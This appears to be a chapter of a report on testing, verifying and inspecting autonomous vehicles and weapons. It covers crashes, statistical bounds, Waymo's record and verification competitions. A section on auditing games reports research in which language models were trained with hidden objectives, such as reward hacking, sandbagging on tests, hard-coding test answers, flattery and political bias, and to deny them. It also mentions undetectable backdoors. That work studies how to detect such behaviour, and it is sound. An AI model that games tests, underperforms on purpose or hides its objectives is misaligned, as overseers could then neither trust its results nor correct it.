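Random trials of the complete system rarely found these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. They found seven near collisions in total, so at least 93 batches contained none.

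These networks were an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about the safety of any later version. It also does not show that someone must see inside every component, because Bak and Tran had only to run the networks, not interpret them. They could cover all the possibilities because each network receives only five numbers. The search aircraft's detector receives a photograph, so nobody could search backwards through all its inputs in the same way. A team could still analyse simpler parts, such as the fallback that keeps the aircraft inside its area.

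### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account in 2019. The software had detected her in time, but its parts then handled the information badly:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
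|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detected her, and the label became "other", with a prediction that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label went back to "other", partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | The label became "bicycle" again, and the software recognised a likely collision but waited one second |
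| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second when its sensors first detected the object, roughly 110 metres away. Hard braking could have stopped the car in about 30 metres. The sensors would have done well in a test that covered only detection at that distance.

The changing labels did so much harm because, whenever an object's label changed, another part of the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was steadily crossing the road, but after each change the software predicted her path as if it had just detected her. Engineers had added the one-second wait for a sensible reason, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies.

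She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety management. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the encounter. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second wait.

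The crash was only partly an interaction failure. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a good review of that component alone could have found the omission. An opaque classifier may have supplied the unstable labels, but the rules about earlier positions and waiting, which turned those labels into a late reaction, were ordinary code that engineers could read.

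### The Patriot missiles

This kind of failure can also happen when components are not opaque. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system identified targets largely by written rules about features such as speed, altitude and flight path. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

A British board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radar missiles were very broad, because they had to cover many types used around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have replied to the battery's signal, had probably lost power without the aircrew noticing. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not easily check the track with a unit that had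 a better picture of the sky. Their instructions allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

Any one of these problems might have been harmless if the other protections had worked. A broad rule for recognising missiles is less dangerous when friendly aircraft reliably identify themselves, and a failed identification signal is less dangerous when the crew can call someone who knows where the aircraft is. A tester could not have worked out from the components' separate failure rates how often all these protections would be missing at once.

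On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared on the operators' screens. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode. The order would have been a precaution in the other mode, but in automatic mode the system fired once the launchers were ready.

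The Patriot cases weaken the argument that understandable components are enough. People could read the rules but did not foresee how the rules, equipment and crews would interact. As with the YFQ-42's autopilot, though, readable components did help afterwards, because investigators could identify the rule the Tornado had matched.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Accidents show how joined systems fail but not how often, because investigators don't study the flights that go well. A better test would be to use component test results to predict how each of many combinations will behave, then compare the predictions with what happens.

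Suppose a laboratory collects five detectors, five trackers and five planners. It tests the 15 components separately and uses the arithmetic at the start of this section to predict a range for the failure rate of each of the 125 possible aircraft. It then runs each aircraft through 1,000 simulated searches and checks a sample of the aircraft in real flights. A thousand searches are enough to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 6% one.

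If nearly all the measured rates fell within the predicted ranges, component results would deserve much more weight for aircraft of this kind. If many fell outside, the laboratory could check recordings from the interfaces to see whether the failures followed inputs outside the conditions of the component tests. Such failures would support the case for contracts, because a monitor could have detected those inputs. Failures in which every input met its stated conditions would weaken that case, because the contracts would have omitted something important. The laboratory could also check whether the best detector with one tracker was still the best with the other four. The study of 16 detectors could not make this kind of comparison because it used only one set of driving software.

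The US Air Force could run a smaller version with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two types of aircraft and six companies' mission software give 12 combinations, and the government owns the interface between them. The Air Force would need to record each company's component results before the combined flights, so that nobody could adjust the predictions afterwards.

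## How much can tests of the whole system show?

A test team that does not trust predictions from component results can fly the assembled aircraft and count its failures. The team then does not have to predict how the components interact, because every flight includes all of them. But flights are slow and expensive, and it takes a great many of them to establish that a failure is rare.

### The basic limit

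Suppose the search aircraft has the same unknown probability p of leaving its assigned area on every flight. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

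p ≈ 3/n

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1% per flight. If the aircraft failed on more than 1% of flights, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 flights are too few to show that.

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
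| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The team therefore needs about 3,000 flights without a failure to support the claim that the aircraft leaves its area on fewer than one flight in a thousand. One failure in 300 flights raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 474 flights in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

### Millions of miles and billions of hours

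Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occurred, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they released their cars.

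Aviation regulators set a much harder target, expecting a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for software by testing it. The test would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer about 342,000 years and a thousand computers 342 years. They also considered using backup programs to reach the target, but the calculation would then depend on how often the programs fail together, and measuring that takes just as long.

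Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If people know nothing about a program except that it has run for a million hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another million.

A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but tests alone cannot show this. These arguments matter less where people can tolerate more failures. A team that would accept losing one search aircraft in a hundred flights could test for that rate in a few months.

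### Four assumptions

The 3/n bound holds only if the team tests the same system that people will use, under the same mix of conditions and in independent trials, and notices every failure.

Software updates change the system. If the team split its 300 flights evenly among 15 successive versions of the planner, only 20 flights tested the latest one, and the bound for that version alone is 14%. The team can count the earlier flights only if it has reason to think the updates did not make the aircraft worse. The YFQ-42 crash shows the risk of relying on another system's record. The long record of General Atomics' standard autopilot did not carry over to the new one, and even 43 clean flights of the new one would have left a bound of about 7%.

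Some systems also change without an update. In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical satellite network whose software changes both when engineers send new code and when the satellites learn from what they observe. After launch, the researchers would repeat the relevant earlier tests and add new ones for each new piece of code. They would also test periodically for worn hardware and for learning that had gone wrong.

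A new theatre changes the conditions. Suppose the search aircraft leaves its area on 0.1% of flights in clear air and 4% of flights in haze. At the test airfield, 5% of flights are hazy, so the overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

An aircraft like this has a 41% chance of completing 300 test flights without a failure, which would give the team its 1% bound. If the aircraft then moves, unchanged, to a coast where half of all flights are hazy, its failure rate rises to 2.05%, about twice the bound. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) warns that tests in controlled surroundings give over-optimistic results and that existing theory cannot reliably predict how well a learned model will perform in new conditions.

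An enemy can make failures more common by choosing the conditions. If smoke affects the aircraft as haze does, an enemy who discovers this can use smoke every time, raising the failure rate to 4%. The rate may rise further if the enemy finds a worse condition that the team never tested. Lanus and colleagues point out that testers may be unable to define an advanced adversary's capabilities in advance. A failure rate measured before a war therefore partly reflects how little the enemy knew at the time.

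Trials are not independent when they share a cause of success or failure. If the team made its 300 flights on ten days, and each day's weather alone decided whether the aircraft would stay inside its area, the team had only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26%. The correct bound would usually lie between 1% and 26%. An enemy also makes outcomes dependent, because a trick that defeats one aircraft is likely to defeat every other copy until engineers correct the fault.

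Testers can easily notice when an aircraft leaves its area, but they cannot tell that it failed to find a car unless someone knew the car was there. If testers notice only half of all failures, an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate they observe means an upper bound of 2% on the actual rate. This is a serious problem with combat records, because often nobody can visit the site afterwards to find out what a weapon hit.

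### Looking for failures

A team can learn more from each run by measuring how close the system came to failing. Two aircraft may each complete 100 flights without leaving their permitted areas. If one never comes within 80 metres of the edge and the other comes within 2 metres on five flights, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3% for both, but the team has good reason to worry about the second aircraft.

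*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for regulators who cannot see inside a robot. The regulator writes rules about how measurements may change over time, such as how long a car may stay out of its lane, and a program calculates by how much each recorded run satisfied or broke each rule. The researchers tried the method on 100 runs of a learned driver in the game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot, then retrained both systems to do better on six rules. The share of runs that satisfied the rules rose by an average of 43.8%, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the six. The researchers state that they do not address rare events, and all 100 game runs used the same unchanging track.

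Engineers can also use a simulator to search for failures. They might start with a flight that comes within 120 metres of the edge, strengthen the wind, keep the change if the aircraft comes closer, and then vary the light or the position of the cars. This may find a failure in an hour that random flights would not produce in a year. But finding 30 failures in 500 runs does not mean the aircraft fails on 6% of flights, because the search favours conditions that are likely to cause failure.

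*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. The paper's own method is for assessment. It divides the possible inputs to a classifier into small cells, estimates the share of inputs in each cell that the classifier gets wrong, multiplies that share by the proportion of inputs in real use expected to fall in the cell, and adds up the results. The calculation about haze is a version with only two cells. The method depends on an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input will occur. This estimate is difficult to get right for a war that has not happened yet.

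### Making rare events common

Testers can make dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and then correct the results for the change. This method, called importance sampling, finds failures quickly, as a search does, but also gives an unbiased estimate of how often they would occur.

Suppose a severe gust occurs on one real flight in 1,000. The team runs 2,000 simulated flights and puts a severe gust in half of them. The aircraft leaves its area on 40 of the 1,000 gusty flights and on none of the 1,000 calm ones. Each simulated flight gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

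- A gusty flight has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
- A calm flight has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998.

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of flights:

(40 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 2,000 = 0.00004

This is a rate of four failures in 100,000 flights. With ordinary sampling, the team would have needed about a million simulated flights to see 40 failures, and would probably have seen none in 2,000 flights.

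A single failure in a calm flight would have added 1.998 / 2,000, or about 0.1%, to the estimate. That is 25 times the whole estimate. A thousand calm flights without a failure cannot rule out a calm failure rate of up to 0.3%. The method therefore gives a precise estimate of failures in gusts, which the team already suspected, but a poor estimate of failures the team did not think of. The team needs either many more calm flights or some other reason to believe the aircraft is safe in calm air.

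Both numbers behind the estimate may be wrong. The team can take the frequency of gusts from weather records, but the 4% failure rate in gusts depends on how well the simulator reproduces the wind, the camera's shaking and the detector's response to blurred images, so the simulator also needs validation. If the real figure is 20%, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The team could check with 50 real flights in severe gusts, using a safeguard to keep the aircraft out of its neighbours' airspace. It should see about two failures if the simulator is right and about ten if the real figure is 20%. These flights are hard to arrange because severe gusts are rare, which is why the team used a simulator.

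In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues reported that one such method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary sampling. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when those moves mattered most, then weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. They also ran a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic, which checks the car's real motion but still relies on a model of how other people drive.

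A simulator can also omit something its builders didn't think of. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security described one case in Air & Space Forces Magazine. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in a simulation that included an opponent but no person aboard the program's own aircraft. When DARPA put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off, many of the new behaviours that had excited its developers made the pilots switch it off at the start of the test.

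### Counting what the team already knows

The bound of 3/n is calculated from the flights alone, without using anything known about the aircraft beforehand. Usually the team has earlier results, a design review or a proof about a runtime limit. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the flight results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which few engineers could honestly supply.

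A conservative Bayesian analysis asks for much less. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the aircraft fails on no more than 1 flight in 1,000. Before flying, its evidence makes it 90% confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. It has no view about the remaining 10%, so the analysis assumes the least favourable possibility, which is that the rate would then be only just above 1 in 1,000 and so hard to distinguish from an acceptable one. The odds in the aircraft's favour start at 90 to 10, or 9. After n clean flights, they are:

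9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and reaching it takes about 830 flights instead of 3,000. If the team starts with only 50% confidence, it needs about 3,270 flights, so prior evidence that weak doesn't reduce the number of flights needed.

Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to self-driving cars in 2019. In a joint article, Dong, Zhao and their co-authors propose basing the prior confidence on evidence about the learned components. The result then depends on the inferences from components to system that many testers distrust. If the detector relies on muddy tracks and nobody knows it, the team's 90% is too high, and the analysis cannot correct it until a flight fails.

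### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have the strongest public record of any autonomous system that works among people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
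|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo plots its own intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table come instead from an exact Poisson calculation, which gives the range of underlying rates consistent with a count of events. Waymo's published figures imply about 183 crashes with injuries, 80 with airbag deployments and 3 with serious injuries or deaths. The calculation treats the human rates as exact.

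Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent. The latest figures are 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% for intersections. The results have held up while the mileage grew almost fivefold and the service spread to new areas.

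The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the interval of 79% to 85%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for doubts about the data.

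Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's participation, partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims across 25 million miles.

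An independent study supports the general result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the three researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of the 736 crashes in their final sample, which included other companies' vehicles, they decided that only 22% met or might have met this standard. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

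The results differ between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the comparison group may also explain part of the gap, because the IIHS researchers used rates for the whole urban area and did not adjust for the streets where Waymo drove most.

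The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two more limits of the study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be injured in a crash. Waymo's response to the second limit is that airbags open even in empty cars, and that crashes in which they opened fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

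### Deaths and new versions

The data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in their data, which ended in 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one is included. With one fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

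Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is good indirect evidence that they are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this evidence about deaths depends on an inference from less serious crashes and on Waymo's own simulator. Both could miss a fault that seldom caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did.

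Waymo also pools data from every version of its software, but this matters less each year because the fleet is growing so quickly. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove about 51 million more in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about 190 crashes with injuries over those 51 million miles, so Waymo could soon notice if a new version made such crashes much more common. But even a quarter with no deaths would only put an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles on the death rate.

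Waymo drives these miles after release. It describes them as a check on its decisions, and says it uses its safety framework, supported by a safety case, to decide whether a new version is ready. So even with the most extensive test of a whole autonomous system, the company still needs other evidence when it decides whether to release a new version.

Waymo's record still strongly supports part of Wood's view. People outside the company have good grounds for believing that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and they can believe this without understanding any of the components. The evidence applies to the streets and weather in which the cars have driven, and to risks that show up in large numbers of ordinary trips.

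### Weapons get far fewer trials

Waymo's cars make more than 500,000 paid trips a week, but a weapon programme may have money for only a few dozen live shots, each of which destroys the weapon. Thirty shots without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 shots without a failure, which would cost $3 billion if each shot cost $1 million.

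Testers can get more data by flying a missile under an aircraft's wing with its sensors working, so that it selects targets but never leaves the aircraft. Two thousand such encounters might cost less than ten live shots and would give a useful estimate of how often the weapon picks the wrong vehicle. But they don't test the missile in its own flight, when its view of the target changes with every turn. Testers have to combine the results with those from live shots and simulations, so they need an argument about how the parts combine.

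The assumptions behind the bound also hold much less well for a weapon than for a taxi. Other drivers in Phoenix do not study Waymo's cars for weaknesses, and the streets will be much the same next month as they are this month. An army may first use a weapon in a country where nobody has tested it, against people who are trying to make it fail. Jack Shanahan warned that an enemy would also corrupt any AI that armed forces did not keep updating, and that this would be worse than having no AI.

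### The American test office

The number of trials also depends on who is available to plan and check them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that lawmakers and the defence secretary would have assessments independent of the people who buy and build weapons. The armed services run most operational tests, but the office approves the plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports on them to Congress.

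In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The department does not appear to have reversed the cut.

The cut did not abolish any tests by itself, and the law still requires major weapons to complete operational testing before full production. It is more likely to affect the work around the tests, where someone has to ask whether the conditions resembled combat, whether 300 flights were 300 independent trials, and whether anyone checked the simulator against real flights. These questions take more time to answer for opaque systems, and a programme manager who wants to start production has little reason to raise them. Shanahan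 had already said that the Pentagon was not well prepared to test software that needs continual updates, and that competition with China could lead it to neglect testing.

### Comparing predictions with service

Comparing test predictions with what happens afterwards would show directly how far people can trust tests of whole systems. In one such study, testers would record a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of each of 40 autonomous systems or major updates before it entered service, along with the conditions under which the bound applied. An independent group would then measure the failure rates in use. If the bounds were sound, at most about two of the 40 rates should exceed their bounds, and six or more would be very unlikely to.

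If many systems exceeded their bounds, the group could use the records to check whether the excess failures followed software updates, occurred in places unlike the test range, or came from causes that the simulator had left out. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as new tests after every update or real flights to check the simulator. Waymo could do this soon for self-driving cars by publishing a predicted rate for each type of crash before it released a new version. Armed forces could start with retired systems, for which they hold both the old test reports and the service records.

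Peacetime service would not include an enemy, so armed forces would have to test separately how the aircraft performs against one. They could give a team of their own experts the aircraft's test report and a month to study it, let the team choose the conditions for the next 100 flights, and compare the failure rate with the original bound. If the team could raise the rate from below 1% to 30%, commanders would know that the bound was of little use in war. A rate that stayed near 1% after several different teams had tried to raise it would be much better evidence than another 100 flights in conditions chosen by the testers.

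## What does inspection find that testing misses?

Experts who spend a month trying to make the search aircraft fail may discover that smoke blinds its detector. A team with the detector's parameters and training data might find the same weakness sooner, or find one that no flight would have revealed. Researchers can check this by planting a known fault, giving investigators different kinds of access, and recording which of them find it. They have done this with language models, which are a poor match for the parts of a vehicle or weapon but allow the most direct comparison.

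### Hunts for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover what someone has secretly trained a model to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In the other, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access makes the difference, and players who already know the answer cannot repeat the game.

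Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the investigator's job to another language model, which can start afresh every time. They trained each copy of one model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. The investigator could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right.

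| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Have the model write what a user might say next | No | 53.2% |
| Supply the opening words of many answers | No | 51.6% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not look inside the model, and they did no better than conversation unless another model wrote a variety of prompts for them. The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models more strongly trained not to confess.

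Access to internals did help in some cases. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active inside the model. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and none of the tools that used internals exposed it. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

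Investigators sometimes failed to use good evidence from inside a model. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its program. The active features were related to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. A team that found a feature for mud in a tank detector could make the same mistake if nobody thought to ask whether the detector worked on dry ground.

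Tools that read internals did not beat questioning in this study, but the investigator was a fairly small model, and skilled people might make better use of the same evidence. Questioning also has an advantage with language models that it lacks with detectors, because a language model can reveal something about its training when it continues a text, while nobody can ask a detector to describe the photographs it learned from.

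The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because brief extra training leaves traces that researchers can read. A dishonest supplier could hide a behaviour more carefully. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a flaw in certain learned models that no efficient inspection will find. A buyer who distrusts a supplier therefore needs some control over how the supplier trains the component, as well as access to the finished network. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage, not accidental faults such as reliance on muddy tracks, which nobody is trying to hide.

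### Searching with and without the parameters

Testers can use a network's parameters without understanding them. A program can calculate from the parameters how a detector's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It can then alter the pixels in whichever direction lowers the score, and repeat. Without the parameters, a tester has to try changes and observe the results.

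The 2026 neural-network verification competition allows a rough comparison of inspection and testing, because one entrant, SobolBox, treated every network as a black box. Ladner and colleagues report that in the eleven sets of problems SobolBox entered, it found 355 counterexamples and the competition's winning tool found 827. Nearly all of the difference came from a set about classifying sentences, in which SobolBox found 203 and the winner found 662. A deliberately simple tool that used the parameters also found 662. In the other ten sets together, SobolBox found 152 and the winner found 165.

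Black-box search therefore found most of the wrong answers in ten of the eleven sets, though it could not prove that a network had none. When a search found nothing, SobolBox sometimes reported the network as safe, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers marked two of its answers wrong. One person developed SobolBox, so a larger team might have narrowed the gap on sentences.

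Another set of problems shows how much ordinary accuracy figures can miss. It used three networks that recognise road signs, the best of which correctly identified 96% of the German signs in its test set. Each problem was to determine whether a network would still recognise a particular sign if every pixel could change by a small amount. The winning tool found a change that caused an error in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved the network safe in any of the other nine. An ordinary camera may never produce an image with these changes. The result matters more in war, when an enemy may look for patterns of paint that fool a detector, although paint cannot control every pixel separately.

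### The present reach of proofs

The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The entrants proposed many of the problems and voted on which ones to include, so the 94% does not measure the share of practical problems that engineers can now solve.

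| Networks | Parameters in each | What the tool had to prove | Time for each problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | The machine stays safe from every state the controller's safety certificate allows | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a region | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
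| Classifier of small photographs | 3.6 million | Small changes to a photograph do not change its label | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The VGGNet-16 result is an advance. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues thought it unlikely that traditional verification methods would ever scale to modern networks. Even the largest version of YOLOv8, a popular family of detectors, has only about 68 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet-16, so size alone no longer prevents a detector from being verified.

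The tools prove much less about large networks than about small ones. For the controllers, the proofs covered every state in a stated range and how the machine would move next, which was possible because two to six numbers describe each machine's state. For the image classifiers, the proofs covered only pictures very close to one photograph.

Detectors also take larger images than most of the networks in the competition. YOLOv8 normally takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers. Only one set of problems had that many inputs, and it had six problems with about an hour for each. The detector in the competition's YOLO problems takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its builders started from an older YOLO design and replaced the main part with a much smaller network to make verification easier. They also required only that at least one of its 845 boxes keep identifying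 the object with a high enough score.

Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but it then makes more mistakes. One competitor trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 2 parts in 255, the standard network labelled 84% of test photographs correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66% kept the right label. At 8 parts in 255, those figures fell to 57% and 35%. If a detector lost that much accuracy, the search aircraft would miss far more cars in return for a guarantee against tiny changes in brightness.

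A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it is faulty. In one competition, eight of the 13 verification tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error, on a set of problems in which the makers had hidden counterexamples to catch unreliable tools. The runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. A test team would be wise to run two independent tools on any property that matters.

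The competition has hardly begun to cover joined components. Until 2026, its standard format for stating problems could not express a property that involved several networks. One set of problems came from a database program in which a first network chooses which of several others will answer. The tools could not easily handle that choice, so the people who prepared the problems trained a single larger network to replace the group. A new format now allows several networks in one problem, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a proved property of a network helps in practice only if someone connects it to what the whole system must do.

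### Inside robot policies

Researchers have only recently begun to apply interpretability to networks that control machines. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that there had been relatively little such work in robotics. Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

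These models often do well in simulated tests and then fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. In one example, a robot reliably puts a can of soup in a basket, but puts it on the floor when the basket is five centimetres further left. Testing found this weakness. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked inside the models for its cause.

Researchers recorded a model's internal activity during one task and copied it into the model during another. When they did this to a model called π0.5, the robot repeated the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random activity of the same strength did not have this effect. The copied activity seemed to represent places rather than objects, because activity that represented "pick up the cup" should have made the robot look for a cup in the new scene.

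Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot arm that had learned to put a soft toy in a bowl and to stack blocks. With activity copied from the block task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials when the instruction was about the toy. With activity copied from the toy task, it handled the toy in 18 of 26 trials when the instruction was about blocks. After they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with copied activity, and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

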